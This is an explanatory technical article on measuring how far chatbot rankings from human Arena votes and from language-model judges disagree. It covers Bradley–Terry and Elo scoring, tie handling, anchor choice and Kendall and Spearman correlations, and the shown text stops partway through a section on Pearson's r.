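# Measuring rank disagreement between human and model-based evaluation of chatbots

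## Why the same chatbots get two rankings

Developers and researchers often rank chatbots by comparing their answers to the same questions. People read two answers and choose the one they prefer, or a language model makes the choice in their place. When both methods are used on the same chatbots, the two rankings often differ. This difference, called rank disagreement, matters because teams usually use the model's ranking as a substitute for human preferences, and most have no human votes of their own to check it against.

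A *system* is a chatbot, or a particular configuration of one, that somebody is ranking. A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other systems. A *vote* is a person's choice between two answers, and a *verdict* is a judge's choice.

### Votes and verdicts

The best-known source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, and the site sends it to two systems and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote for either answer, call the match a tie, or choose "both are bad". The site reveals the systems' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the official ranking only if the voter did not know the names. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

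Visitors to the site choose the better of two answers instead of marking each one because a large crowd will not share one grading standard, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of systems that had not changed in the meantime. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so voters had become harder to satisfy. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger system's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

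A model judge works from the same material as a human rater. In a typical set-up, used in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), it receives the question and two answers without the systems' names, writes a brief justification and ends with a line that reads A, B or tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this pairwise comparison. It also describes judges that score a single answer and judges that grade with a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Scoring single answers takes less work, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, but the scores can miss subtle differences and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge. Judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position. Evaluators usually address this by asking twice, with the answers swapped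 the second time, and counting a win only when the same answer wins both times. Otherwise they record a tie.

Developers use model judges mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues regard human evaluation as the gold standard, but they give two reasons for automating it. A model can judge far more comparisons, and it provides a written explanation with each verdict. Even Arena, which has millions of voters, uses a model to rank new chatbots before people have voted on them. For its AutoEval scores, Arena trains the model on human preferences and has it cast votes, which produces a ranking in under an hour instead of days. Arena then updates the score as human votes arrive.

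Most teams have no such stream of votes to correct them later. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc, with evaluators typically reporting a figure for agreement between the judge and people and treating it as enough to justify replacing the people. The decision to replace people therefore rests on one figure, which can measure two quite different things.

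### Item level and system level

*Item-level* agreement concerns single answers or pairs of answers, such as whether the judge chose the same answer as the voter on a given question. *System-level* agreement concerns scores or ranks aggregated over many items, such as whether the judge puts the systems in the same order as the voters.

A judge's agreement with human voters on individual questions can be high while its agreement with their ranking is low, or the reverse. Suppose that voters prefer system A to system B on 64 questions out of 100, and that a judge reverses their choice at random on 30% of the questions. The judge will still pick A about 56 times, so it ranks the two systems as the voters do. Now suppose that voters prefer A on 52 questions out of 100, and that a judge differs from them on only three, each time in favor of B. The judge then prefers B, 51 to 49, even though it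 agrees with the voters on 97% of the questions.

In November 2026, Han and Kim measured agreement at both levels on the same data. They gave five current judges 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine systems, and each comparison had a human vote. At the item level they used Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The median kappa over the five judges was 0.22. At the system level they used Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the number of all pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the best judges ordered 34 as the voters did, and the worst judge ordered 21.

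Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the best judges, had a tau of 0.89 but a kappa of just 0.27. Part of the gap comes from the human votes. Only one person voted on each comparison, so if that person had unusual taste, a sound verdict counted as a disagreement. Averaging over many votes removes much of that noise from the ranking, but not from kappa. Even with averaging, some judges' rankings did not match the human ranking closely. Han and Kim predicted before the study that the median tau would exceed 0.8, and it did not.

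### From choices to scores

A ranking at the system level needs some way to turn thousands of choices into one number per system. The simplest number is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a system wins against an opponent. Overall win rates mislead when systems have met different opponents, since a mediocre system can win often against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, allows for the strength of the opposition. It assigns each system a strength, and if a and b are the strengths of systems A and B, the chance that A wins is

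P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes or verdicts most probable. Each system's resulting strength is its *Bradley–Terry score*. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. The formula uses only the difference a − b, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the win probabilities.

Leaderboards normally publish these strengths on the *Elo scale*, which comes from chess. To convert, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds 1500. The 1500 is arbitrary and the gaps carry all the information. For a system with a lead of d points,

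expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chatbot with a 100-point lead has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%. A 400-point lead gives it odds of 10 to 1, which is a win rate of about 91%.

The scale also gives a prediction for two systems that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat C about 76% of the time. This prediction assumes that one number per system is enough. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

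Chess federations update ratings after each game instead of fitting all games at once. They add K × (S − E) to a player's rating, where S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the win rate that the old ratings predicted, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. The early chatbot leaderboards copied this procedure, so their ratings depended on the order of the matches. If two systems start at 1000 with K = 32 and each wins one match, the winner of the second match finishes ahead. For example, if A wins first, the ratings go to 1016 and 984. B's win is then a mild upset and earns slightly more than 16 points, so B finishes about three points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the two systems equal strength whatever the order, because each has one win.

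A three-point difference hardly matters, but the effect of match order grows over a long series. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two systems and then reshuffled the same results. The ratings were stable when one system won at least 60% of the time. When the true win rate was near 50%, the two ratings kept crossing within a single sequence, and the ranking settled only after averaging over 100 or more shuffles. Elo ratings updated after each match are therefore least dependable for systems of similar quality.

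In the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group then running the site, announced its move to Bradley–Terry and explained why the chess rating procedure was unsuitable. Running updates give recent games more weight, which suits players who improve or decline. A fixed version of a chatbot does neither, and the site has the whole history of matches, so it can use them all together. The new scores were very close to the old ones, which LMSYS had already averaged over 1,000 shuffles, but the confidence intervals improved because they now reflected the number of votes behind each score.

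### A worked example from 2023

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) published human and model-based scores for the same eight chatbots in *QLoRA*. To their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that GPT-4's ratings of chatbots tracked human judgment. The paper mainly presents a more efficient way to adapt large language models, which they used to build the Guanaco chatbots, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They compared these with GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and the open chatbot Vicuna-13B. Newer systems have since overtaken all eight, but the table of scores is still useful because it is small enough to check by hand.

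Dettmers and colleagues used the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts from varied categories. For every pair of systems, GPT-4 compared the answers in both orders, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained its choice. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also judged each comparison. The researchers then computed running Elo scores, starting at 1000 with K = 32, and averaged them over 10,000 random orderings of the matches to remove the effect of match order.

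| System | Elo, human raters | Rank, human raters | Elo, GPT-4 as judge | Rank, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1 | 1348 | 1 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 2 | 1022 | 2 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 3 | 879 | 8 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 4 | 992 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 5 | 974 | 4 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 6 | 913 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 916 | 7 | 966 | 5 |
| Bard | 909 | 8 | 902 | 7 |

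The Elo scores from the two tournaments can be compared, even though Elo has no fixed zero, because both sets average 1000. Every system started at 1000, and each match moves points from one system to the other, so the average stays the same.

Guanaco-7B's rank differs most between the two evaluations. The smallest of the Guanaco models, it came third with the human raters and last with GPT-4, with scores 131 points apart. GPT-4's own score differs by even more. It scored 1176 with people and 1348 when GPT-4 judged a tournament in which it also competed. Its rank doesn't show this gap, since it came first both times. Dettmers and colleagues equate the 172 extra points with about 20% more probability of winning against an opponent, and they list the gap among the possible biases of automated evaluation. In Arena's September 2026 count, current judges still preferred their own responses 70%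 more often than people did.

Dettmers and colleagues report a system-level Kendall's tau of 0.43 and a Spearman's rho, the correlation between the two lists of ranks, of 0.55, although the printed ranks give somewhat higher values for both. At the item level they used Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that can handle more than two raters. It was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the majority vote of the human raters, and 0.42 among the human raters, who agreed less when both systems were strong. The researchers also disagreed with one another about many of the answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B that they compared by hand.

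The paper concludes that model-based evaluation is "a somewhat reliable alternative to human evaluation", though its abstract more warmly calls it "a cheap and reasonable alternative". The figures fit the cautious wording better. The kappa of 0.25 between the model and humans looks less poor beside the 0.42 among humans, but the model moved one of the eight systems from third place to last, which would mislead anyone deciding whether to use that system.

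Most of the disagreement in this table seems to come from a single system, Guanaco-7B, which ranks much lower under GPT-4 than under the human raters. A coefficient such as tau combines that large drop and a few swaps between neighbors into one number. It is also unclear how firmly the data support the disagreement. The human raters separated Guanaco-7B from Guanaco-33B by one point on 80 prompts, and other prompts or other workers might have reversed their order. Chance in a small sample could explain part of Guanaco-7B's drop, but GPT-4 may also have marked down something the workers liked or caught errors they missed. An evaluator would need further measurements to tell these explanations apart.

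## Choosing the human reference and setting up the judge

A human ranking and a model judge's ranking of the same chatbots can differ even when the judge is sound. The people and the judge may have read different answers, or the evaluator may have turned their choices into scores in different ways. A correlation coefficient doesn't separate these causes from the judge's own errors, so the evaluator has to decide how to set up both rankings before calculating it. This means choosing the *human reference ranking*, the ranking from human votes used as the standard for the judge's, and choosing the judge's prompts, the chatbots' opponents and the scoring method.

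### Matching systems, prompts and answers

Ideally, people and the judge compare the same answers to the same prompts. In the 2023 comparison by Dettmers and colleagues, human raters and GPT-4 judged answers to the same prompts, so a difference in prompts can't explain why they ranked Guanaco-7B so differently.

Evaluators without raters of their own usually use Arena's published scores. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, because Arena had released the outcomes of its comparisons but not all of the questions and answers. The judge's ranking and the human ranking are then based on different prompts, which may differ in language, for example. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to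 43.5% in January 2025. If a system is especially good in Russian, a judge that reads only English prompts will rank it lower than the voters did, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Arena publishes separate rankings by category, so an evaluator can at least pick the one closest to the judge's prompts.

The systems have to match too, down to their settings, so a product name alone isn't enough to identify one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists claude-opus-5-high and claude-opus-5-max as separate entries, since the same model can answer differently when it spends more effort on reasoning.

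### Which votes count

Arena's voters are volunteers. Singh and colleagues point out that software developers are overrepresented among them, and that a released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Paid raters or a company's own customers might rank the chatbots differently, and the choice of human raters can matter as much as the choice of judge.

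Arena also changes which votes it counts. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its other filters more consistently. Arena reported that the January change barely changed the rankings, though scores based on few votes could shift more.

A larger change came in May 2026, when the leaderboards began to include votes from one-to-one chats that the site had converted into comparisons. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, and they produce no ties because Arena leaves out those where the user skips the vote. They also introduced two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards systems from the same company as the one that answered earlier in the conversation. Human rankings from April and June 2026 therefore rest on somewhat different kinds of votes, and an evaluator should record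 the date of the ranking they use.

Arena handles such biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. If x measures how two answers differ in some respect, the fit estimates a coefficient c along with the strengths a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + c·x)))

The term c·x absorbs the effect of x, so the strengths no longer include it. Style adjustment works the same way, with x representing differences in length or formatting. The adjusted strengths estimate which system people would prefer if the answers looked alike.

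Adjusting the human ranking for style affects the comparison with a judge. If voters and the judge favour long answers equally, the judge looks accurate against the unadjusted human ranking but biased towards long-winded systems against the adjusted one. Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. An evaluator should adjust neither ranking to test whether the judge predicts votes, and both to compare the substance of the answers. Leaderboards may also differ in whether they adjust for style. In August 2025 Arena returned its ranking of search systems to the unadjusted formula, because style affected those votes differently.

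### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticizes Arena as unfair. Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 systems from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, and they disclose this in the paper. Arena published a point-by-point reply. Much of the argument is about whether providers compete on equal terms, which matters less if you only need a reference ranking, but three of the complaints are about the scores.

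The first complaint concerns private testing. Arena lets providers test unreleased systems under code names, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. They had to infer who made each variant from its own answers, so the count is approximate. If a provider publishes only its best result, the score will tend to be too high. Even when all N variants are equally good, their measured scores scatter by chance, and the highest is on average above the true strength:

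E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

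Arena's figure is plausible for variants of equal strength. If each variant has 3,000 votes and wins about half its comparisons, its score has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The best of 50 such scores lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, or 14 points. A gain of 50 points requires variants that differ in strength, and in that case the provider has found a system that voters prefer.

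Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other systems between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is right, but it also means that noise alone can put identical systems several places apart, which is a problem for anyone using the ranking as a reference.

An 11-point advantage means an expected win rate of 51.6%, which is enough to change the order only of systems with close scores. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested system as "preliminary" until it has received enough votes after release. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by leaving those systems out or waiting for the votes. A mismatch of versions is harder to correct. Singh and colleagues warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the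 provider offers to the public. If it isn't, an evaluator who collects answers from the public version is having the judge rate a different system from the one people voted on.

The second complaint is that Arena samples systems unequally. On some days a single system from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of all comparisons, while no system from the small company Reka passed 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best systems more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Unequal sampling doesn't bias a Bradley–Terry fit by itself, but it widens the intervals for rarely shown systems.

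Retiring systems can distort a ranking more. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 systems had almost stopped appearing in Arena, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. In a small simulation, they gave system B a 90% chance of beating system D on one type of task and a 20% chance on another, and shifted the mix of tasks from the first type to the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the order of all four systems. Arena's prompts also shift over time, so a reference ranking is safest when its systems collected their votes in the same period.

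The third complaint is about access to data. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected that the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the true share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because of how they define "open". The paper counts models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, and its two categories add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

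Singh and colleagues then tested whether training on Arena data helps. They trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of their comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't improve. Arena replied that a language model, not human voters, had judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't prove anything about Arena itself.

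The objection is fair, but it doesn't remove the worry when we evaluate judges. The experiment shows that training on Arena data raises a system's ratings from a model judge on Arena prompts. If it also raises ratings from Arena's voters, the two rankings will agree because they favor the same systems, and neither will represent users who ask other things. Arena is a good reference for what Arena's visitors prefer. A team with different users should add a few hundred prompts and votes of its own.

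### Prompts, judge model and answer format

Gao and colleagues ran the most useful controlled comparison of judge setups. They took 18 systems that ranked high on Arena in July 2024, kept Arena's ranking as a fixed reference, and varied the prompts, the judge model, the form of the judge's answer and the aggregation method.

The study used two prompt sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which has 805 general instructions. It tested twelve judges, four from OpenAI and eight open models. A judge could choose the better of two answers, compare them on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", or score each answer separately from 0 to 9. In the pairwise formats, the judge saw each pair in both orders. Kendall's tau with the Arena ranking was as follows for four of the judges.

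| Judge | Prompt set | Choice between two answers, Bradley–Terry | Five-point comparison, Bradley–Terry | Single scores, averaged | Single scores turned into pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AlpacaEval | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | Arena-Hard | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
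| Llama-3.1-70B | AlpacaEval | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Arena-Hard | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | AlpacaEval | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Arena-Hard | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Eighteen systems form 153 pairs, so each pair whose order flips changes tau by 0.013. The gap between 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo in the first column of results is three pairs, which could easily be chance. Mixtral's 0.39 on AlpacaEval means 47 pairs are in the wrong order, which is harder to attribute to chance.

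Changing the prompts from AlpacaEval to Arena-Hard usually raised the correlation with the reference ranking. When judges chose between two answers, Spearman's rho rose from 0.88 to 0.94 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.74 for Mixtral. Gao and colleagues write that Arena-Hard always gave the higher correlation, but their table has exceptions, such as the drop from 0.73 to 0.56 for Llama in the last column. Arena-Hard also has an advantage here because its prompts come from the same site as the reference ranking. This result isn't a good reason to switch for a team whose users write prompts more like AlpacaEval's than like those of Arena's visitors.

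The judge model made the largest difference. When judges chose between two answers on Arena-Hard, rho ranged from 0.94 for GPT-4o to 0.28 for two small open models. Far stronger judges have since replaced all twelve, but Han and Kim still found a spread among five current judges. An evaluator also can't choose a judge by item-level accuracy alone. Gao and colleagues ranked the judges by accuracy on single comparisons and by how well they reproduced the human ranking of systems in the same data, and the two orders differed substantially.

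The five-point scale offers more detail but seldom helped. On AlpacaEval it cut Llama's tau from 0.76 to 0.36, possibly because weaker judges handle complicated instructions badly. Single scores worked very well for the strongest judges and gave the highest figure in the table, 0.87, but they worked poorly for Llama when averaged. Gao and colleagues found that smaller judges gave nearly the same score to almost every answer, so the averages hardly separated the systems. Turning the scores into pairwise wins kept the slight differences between answers to the same prompt, which raised Llama's tau on AlpacaEval from 0.40 to 0.73. However, the same conversion lowered Mixtral's tau on Arena-Hard from 0.52 to 0.20.

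Bradley–Terry scores and plain win rates gave identical correlations for all four judges when every system met every other and the judge chose between two answers. This always happens in a balanced round-robin, because Bradley–Terry scores then rank systems by total wins. The two rankings can differ only when systems face different opponents or play different numbers of matches. With the five-point scale, Gao and colleagues counted a "much better" verdict as six wins and a "better" one as two, so some pairs in effect played more matches than others. GPT-4o's tau on AlpacaEval was then 0.50 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.44 with win rates.

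For these four judges alone, Gao and colleagues report 96 combinations of judge, prompts, format and aggregation, with tau ranging from 0.11 to 0.87. Evaluators who try many combinations and report the best one repeat the mistake that Singh and colleagues describe in providers, because the best score is partly luck. Evaluators should settle on a set-up before checking how well it agrees with the human ranking. Even a set-up that agrees well with the human ranking here agrees much less when the systems are close in quality.

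### Comparing every system with one opponent

In a full round-robin of 18 systems on 500 prompts, a judge that reads each pair in both orders must give 153,000 verdicts. To reduce this number, many benchmarks compare every system with a single fixed opponent, called an *anchor*, which takes only 17,000 verdicts. With GPT-4o as the judge on Arena-Hard, Gao and colleagues got a tau of 0.83 using an early version of GPT-4 as the anchor, against 0.80 for the round-robin. They also noticed that most strong judges agreed less with Arena when the anchor was a stronger system.

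*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) examines how the choice of anchor affects rankings. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 systems on an enlarged Arena-Hard of 750 prompts, giving about 866,000 verdicts. The researchers then used each system in turn as the anchor, ranked the systems using only comparisons with that anchor, and checked the result against the same judge's round-robin ranking and Arena's ranking.

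With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the anchor rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the round-robin ranking but only 0.48 with the human ranking. The full round-robin reached just 0.495 with the human ranking, so on average its extra verdicts would have put only about two more of the 231 pairs in the human order. Most of the disagreement with the human ranking therefore has causes other than the anchor. Some of it probably comes from the judge, and some may come from the set-up, because the researchers had only Arena's published scores and could not match its prompts or answers.

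A bad anchor lowers agreement considerably, though. Tau with the round-robin ranking ranged from 0.96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked system, to 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest of the 22. o3 was also the worst anchor for agreement with the human ranking, with a tau of 0.32. For each of the five judges, the gap in agreement with people between the best and worst anchors was 0.18 to 0.31, as large as the gap between the best and worst judges.

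Very strong and very weak anchors fail because they give the same result against everyone. The anchor o3 beat all the other systems on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't show how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* for two systems if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure.

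An evaluator needs more prompts when a smaller share of them is informative. A sign test needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one system wins 55% of the informative comparisons against another, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With o3 as the anchor, about 45% of prompts are informative, so the evaluator needs about 1,370 prompts in total, nearly twice what the benchmark has.

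Mid-ranked anchors did best overall. Qwen3 32B had the highest agreement with people (0.58) but only average agreement with the round-robin (0.905). With 22 anchors to choose from, some will match the human ranking well by luck, so it would be a mistake to choose an anchor for its human tau. It is better to choose one from the middle of a similar leaderboard and then test it on a small sample. Ten prompts were enough for Don-Yehiya and colleagues to identify the least informative anchors. The anchor should be mid-ranked relative to the systems under comparison, so a set of frontier systems needs a strong anchor.

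Their first advice is to do without an anchor where possible. With three systems, a full round-robin takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each system with an outside anchor. If the question is whether a new version beats the old one, the two can be compared directly, without ranking the other systems.

### Draws and the choice of statistical model

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes about 1.37 million Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. How an evaluator counts ties changes the measured gap between two systems. Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20, and 40 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each system, as is usual, A has a win rate of 60% and a lead of about 70 Elo points. If the evaluator drops the ties, A's win rate rises to about 67% and its lead to about 120 points.

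Two older models treat a tie as a separate outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, a voter declares a tie when the difference in perceived quality falls below a threshold. The Davidson model, with strengths written as π_A = e^a and π_B = e^b, sets

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

where ν controls how common ties are. In both, ties are most likely between equally strong systems.

Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter predicted Arena's ties badly, so they let it vary between chatbots. They also allowed for correlations between chatbots' performances. With the standard versions included, they fitted 30 statistical models to the same votes on 129 chatbots. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was at least 0.96, and the top places were more stable than the lower ones.

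A tau of 0.96 among 129 systems still leaves about 165 of the 8,256 pairs in opposite orders, but this is small compared with the effect of the judge, the prompts or a poor anchor. The differences could be larger with a few hundred votes instead of a million. Among the richer models, those with the most tie parameters fitted the data best but predicted new ties worse than simpler ones did.

A more basic disagreement is about what a draw means. The half-win rule treats a draw as evidence that two systems are equal, so it pulls their scores together. Critics of the rule think a draw often means the question was too easy to separate the systems. On three sets of arena data, ratings that ignored draws predicted the outcomes of comparisons, including draws, with a 1–3% relative improvement over ratings that used them. Draws were also 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as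 likely on highly objective ones, where two correct answers may be about equally good.

The evidence favors the critics on easy questions, but the gain from ignoring draws is modest, and doing so discards information, since two systems that tie on hard, open-ended questions probably are close. The choice will seldom matter much for a rank correlation, but it matters more when comparing the size of score gaps, as the example of 70 and 120 points shows.

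The worst option is to treat ties differently in the human and judge rankings. A judge that records a win only when it gives the same verdict in both response orders can produce many ties, and these reflect position bias as well as equal quality. If the human ranking counts ties as half-wins and the judge's ranking discards them, some of the difference between the rankings comes only from how ties are counted.

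### What to fix and report

Before calculating any coefficient, an evaluator should fix the following and publish it with the result:

- The exact version and reasoning setting of every system, and whether the public version is the one that people voted on.
- The source, date and category of the human ranking, who voted, and how many votes each system has. Leave out systems with a "preliminary" score.
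- Whether people and the judge saw the same prompts and the same answers. If they did not, say how the two sets differ.
- The judge's version, its full instructions and the form of its answer, with both orders of each pair if it compares answers.
- The treatment of ties and style, which should be the same for both rankings.
- The opponents. For an anchor, give its place among the systems and the share of informative prompts.
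- The aggregation method, and how many other set-ups the evaluator tried before settling on this one.

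## Calculating how far two rankings disagree

Several measures can quantify the difference between two rankings. For the eight chatbots in the 2023 table, the measures below give values from 0.57 to 0.93, on scales where 1 means identical rankings. The values differ because some measures count pairs of systems in the wrong order or the places each system moved, while others use the scores or give most weight to the top of the list.

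The following table has the data for most of the calculations. The last column is each system's Elo score with GPT-4 as judge minus its score with human raters.

| System | Human rank | GPT-4's rank | Places moved | Places moved, squared | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +172 |
| Guanaco-65B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Guanaco-7B | 3 | 8 | 5 | 25 | −131 |
| Guanaco-33B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −17 |
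| Vicuna-13B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Guanaco-13B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −62 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | +50 |
| Bard | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| Sum | | | 10 | 32 | −6 |

### Pairs in the wrong order: Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares the systems two at a time. A pair is *concordant* if both rankings put the two systems in the same order and *discordant* if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n systems,

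τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

To count discordant pairs by hand, we can list the systems in human order and write down the judge's rank of each, which gives 1, 2, 8, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7. A pair is discordant if the larger number comes first. The 8 (Guanaco-7B) comes before five smaller numbers, and the 6 comes before the 5. So 6 of the 28 pairs are discordant, and tau is (22 − 6)/28, or 0.571.

If p is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order in both rankings, tau equals 2p − 1. Here p is 22/28, so GPT-4 and the human raters agree on the order of 79% of the pairs of chatbots. Tau gives every pair equal weight, whether it is first against second or seventh against eighth.

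With eight systems, each discordant pair lowers Kendall's tau by 0.071, so tau can't take any value between 0.571 and 0.643. A third decimal place is therefore useful only for recovering the number of discordant pairs.

Tied systems need a decision. The simplest rule, called tau-a, leaves the formula as it is, and a tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant. Tau-b shrinks the denominator to allow for ties:

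τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j))

T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human ranking, and T_j is the number tied only in the judge's. If an evaluator treats the human scores of Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-33B, 1010 and 1009, as a tie, the two rankings have 22 concordant pairs, 5 discordant pairs and one tied pair. Tau-a is then 17/28, or 0.607, and tau-b is 17/√(28 × 27), or 0.618.

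The two versions can differ much more when a judge produces many ties. Take a judge that puts GPT-4 first and ties the other seven systems. It has 7 concordant pairs, no discordant ones and 21 ties, so tau-a is 0.25 and tau-b is 0.5. That tau-b is close to the 0.571 above, though this judge has ranked nothing below first place. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) explains that statisticians devised tau-a to measure a ranking's accuracy against a reference and tau-b to measure agreement between two rankings of equal standing. By that logic, tau-a suits a comparison with a human reference ranking. However, Gao and colleagues use the tie-adjusted formula, as does the widely used Python library SciPy by default. An evaluator can avoid misunderstandings by reporting the number of tied pairs alongside either version.

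### Places moved: Spearman's rho and the mean rank shift

If there are no ties, and dᵢ is the number of places that system i moved, Spearman's rho is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared moves add up to 32, so rho is 1 − 192/504, or 0.619. If systems tie, they share their average rank, and the evaluator has to compute the correlation of the ranks directly. Guanaco-7B's fall of five places accounts for 25 of the 32. Because rho squares the moves, one fall of five places lowers it as much as 25 moves of one place. Rho suits an evaluator who can tolerate swaps between neighboring systems but not a system ranked far from where people put it.

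Rho is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings, as it is here, and Gao and colleagues note that rho is more widely used. A reader who compares one benchmark's rho with another's tau will think the first benchmark is better even when the rankings are equally good.

The *mean rank shift* is easier to explain to people who don't use correlations. It is the average number of places a system moved, without regard to direction:

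mean rank shift = Σ |dᵢ| / n

The mean difference in rank for the eight chatbots is 10/8, or 1.25 places. The possible range depends on the number of systems. With eight, two unrelated rankings would differ by about 2.6 places on average, and the largest possible mean is 4, when one ranking reverses the other. The mean does not show how uneven the moves are. The median is one place, and seven of the eight systems moved two places or fewer.

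### Scores instead of ranks: Pearson's r

The human raters put Guanaco-7B, Guanaco-33B and Guanaco-65B within 14 points of one another and GPT-4 153 points ahead of all three. Ranks discard that information. Pearson's r keeps it by correlating the scores. With x for the human scores, y for the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ for their means,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

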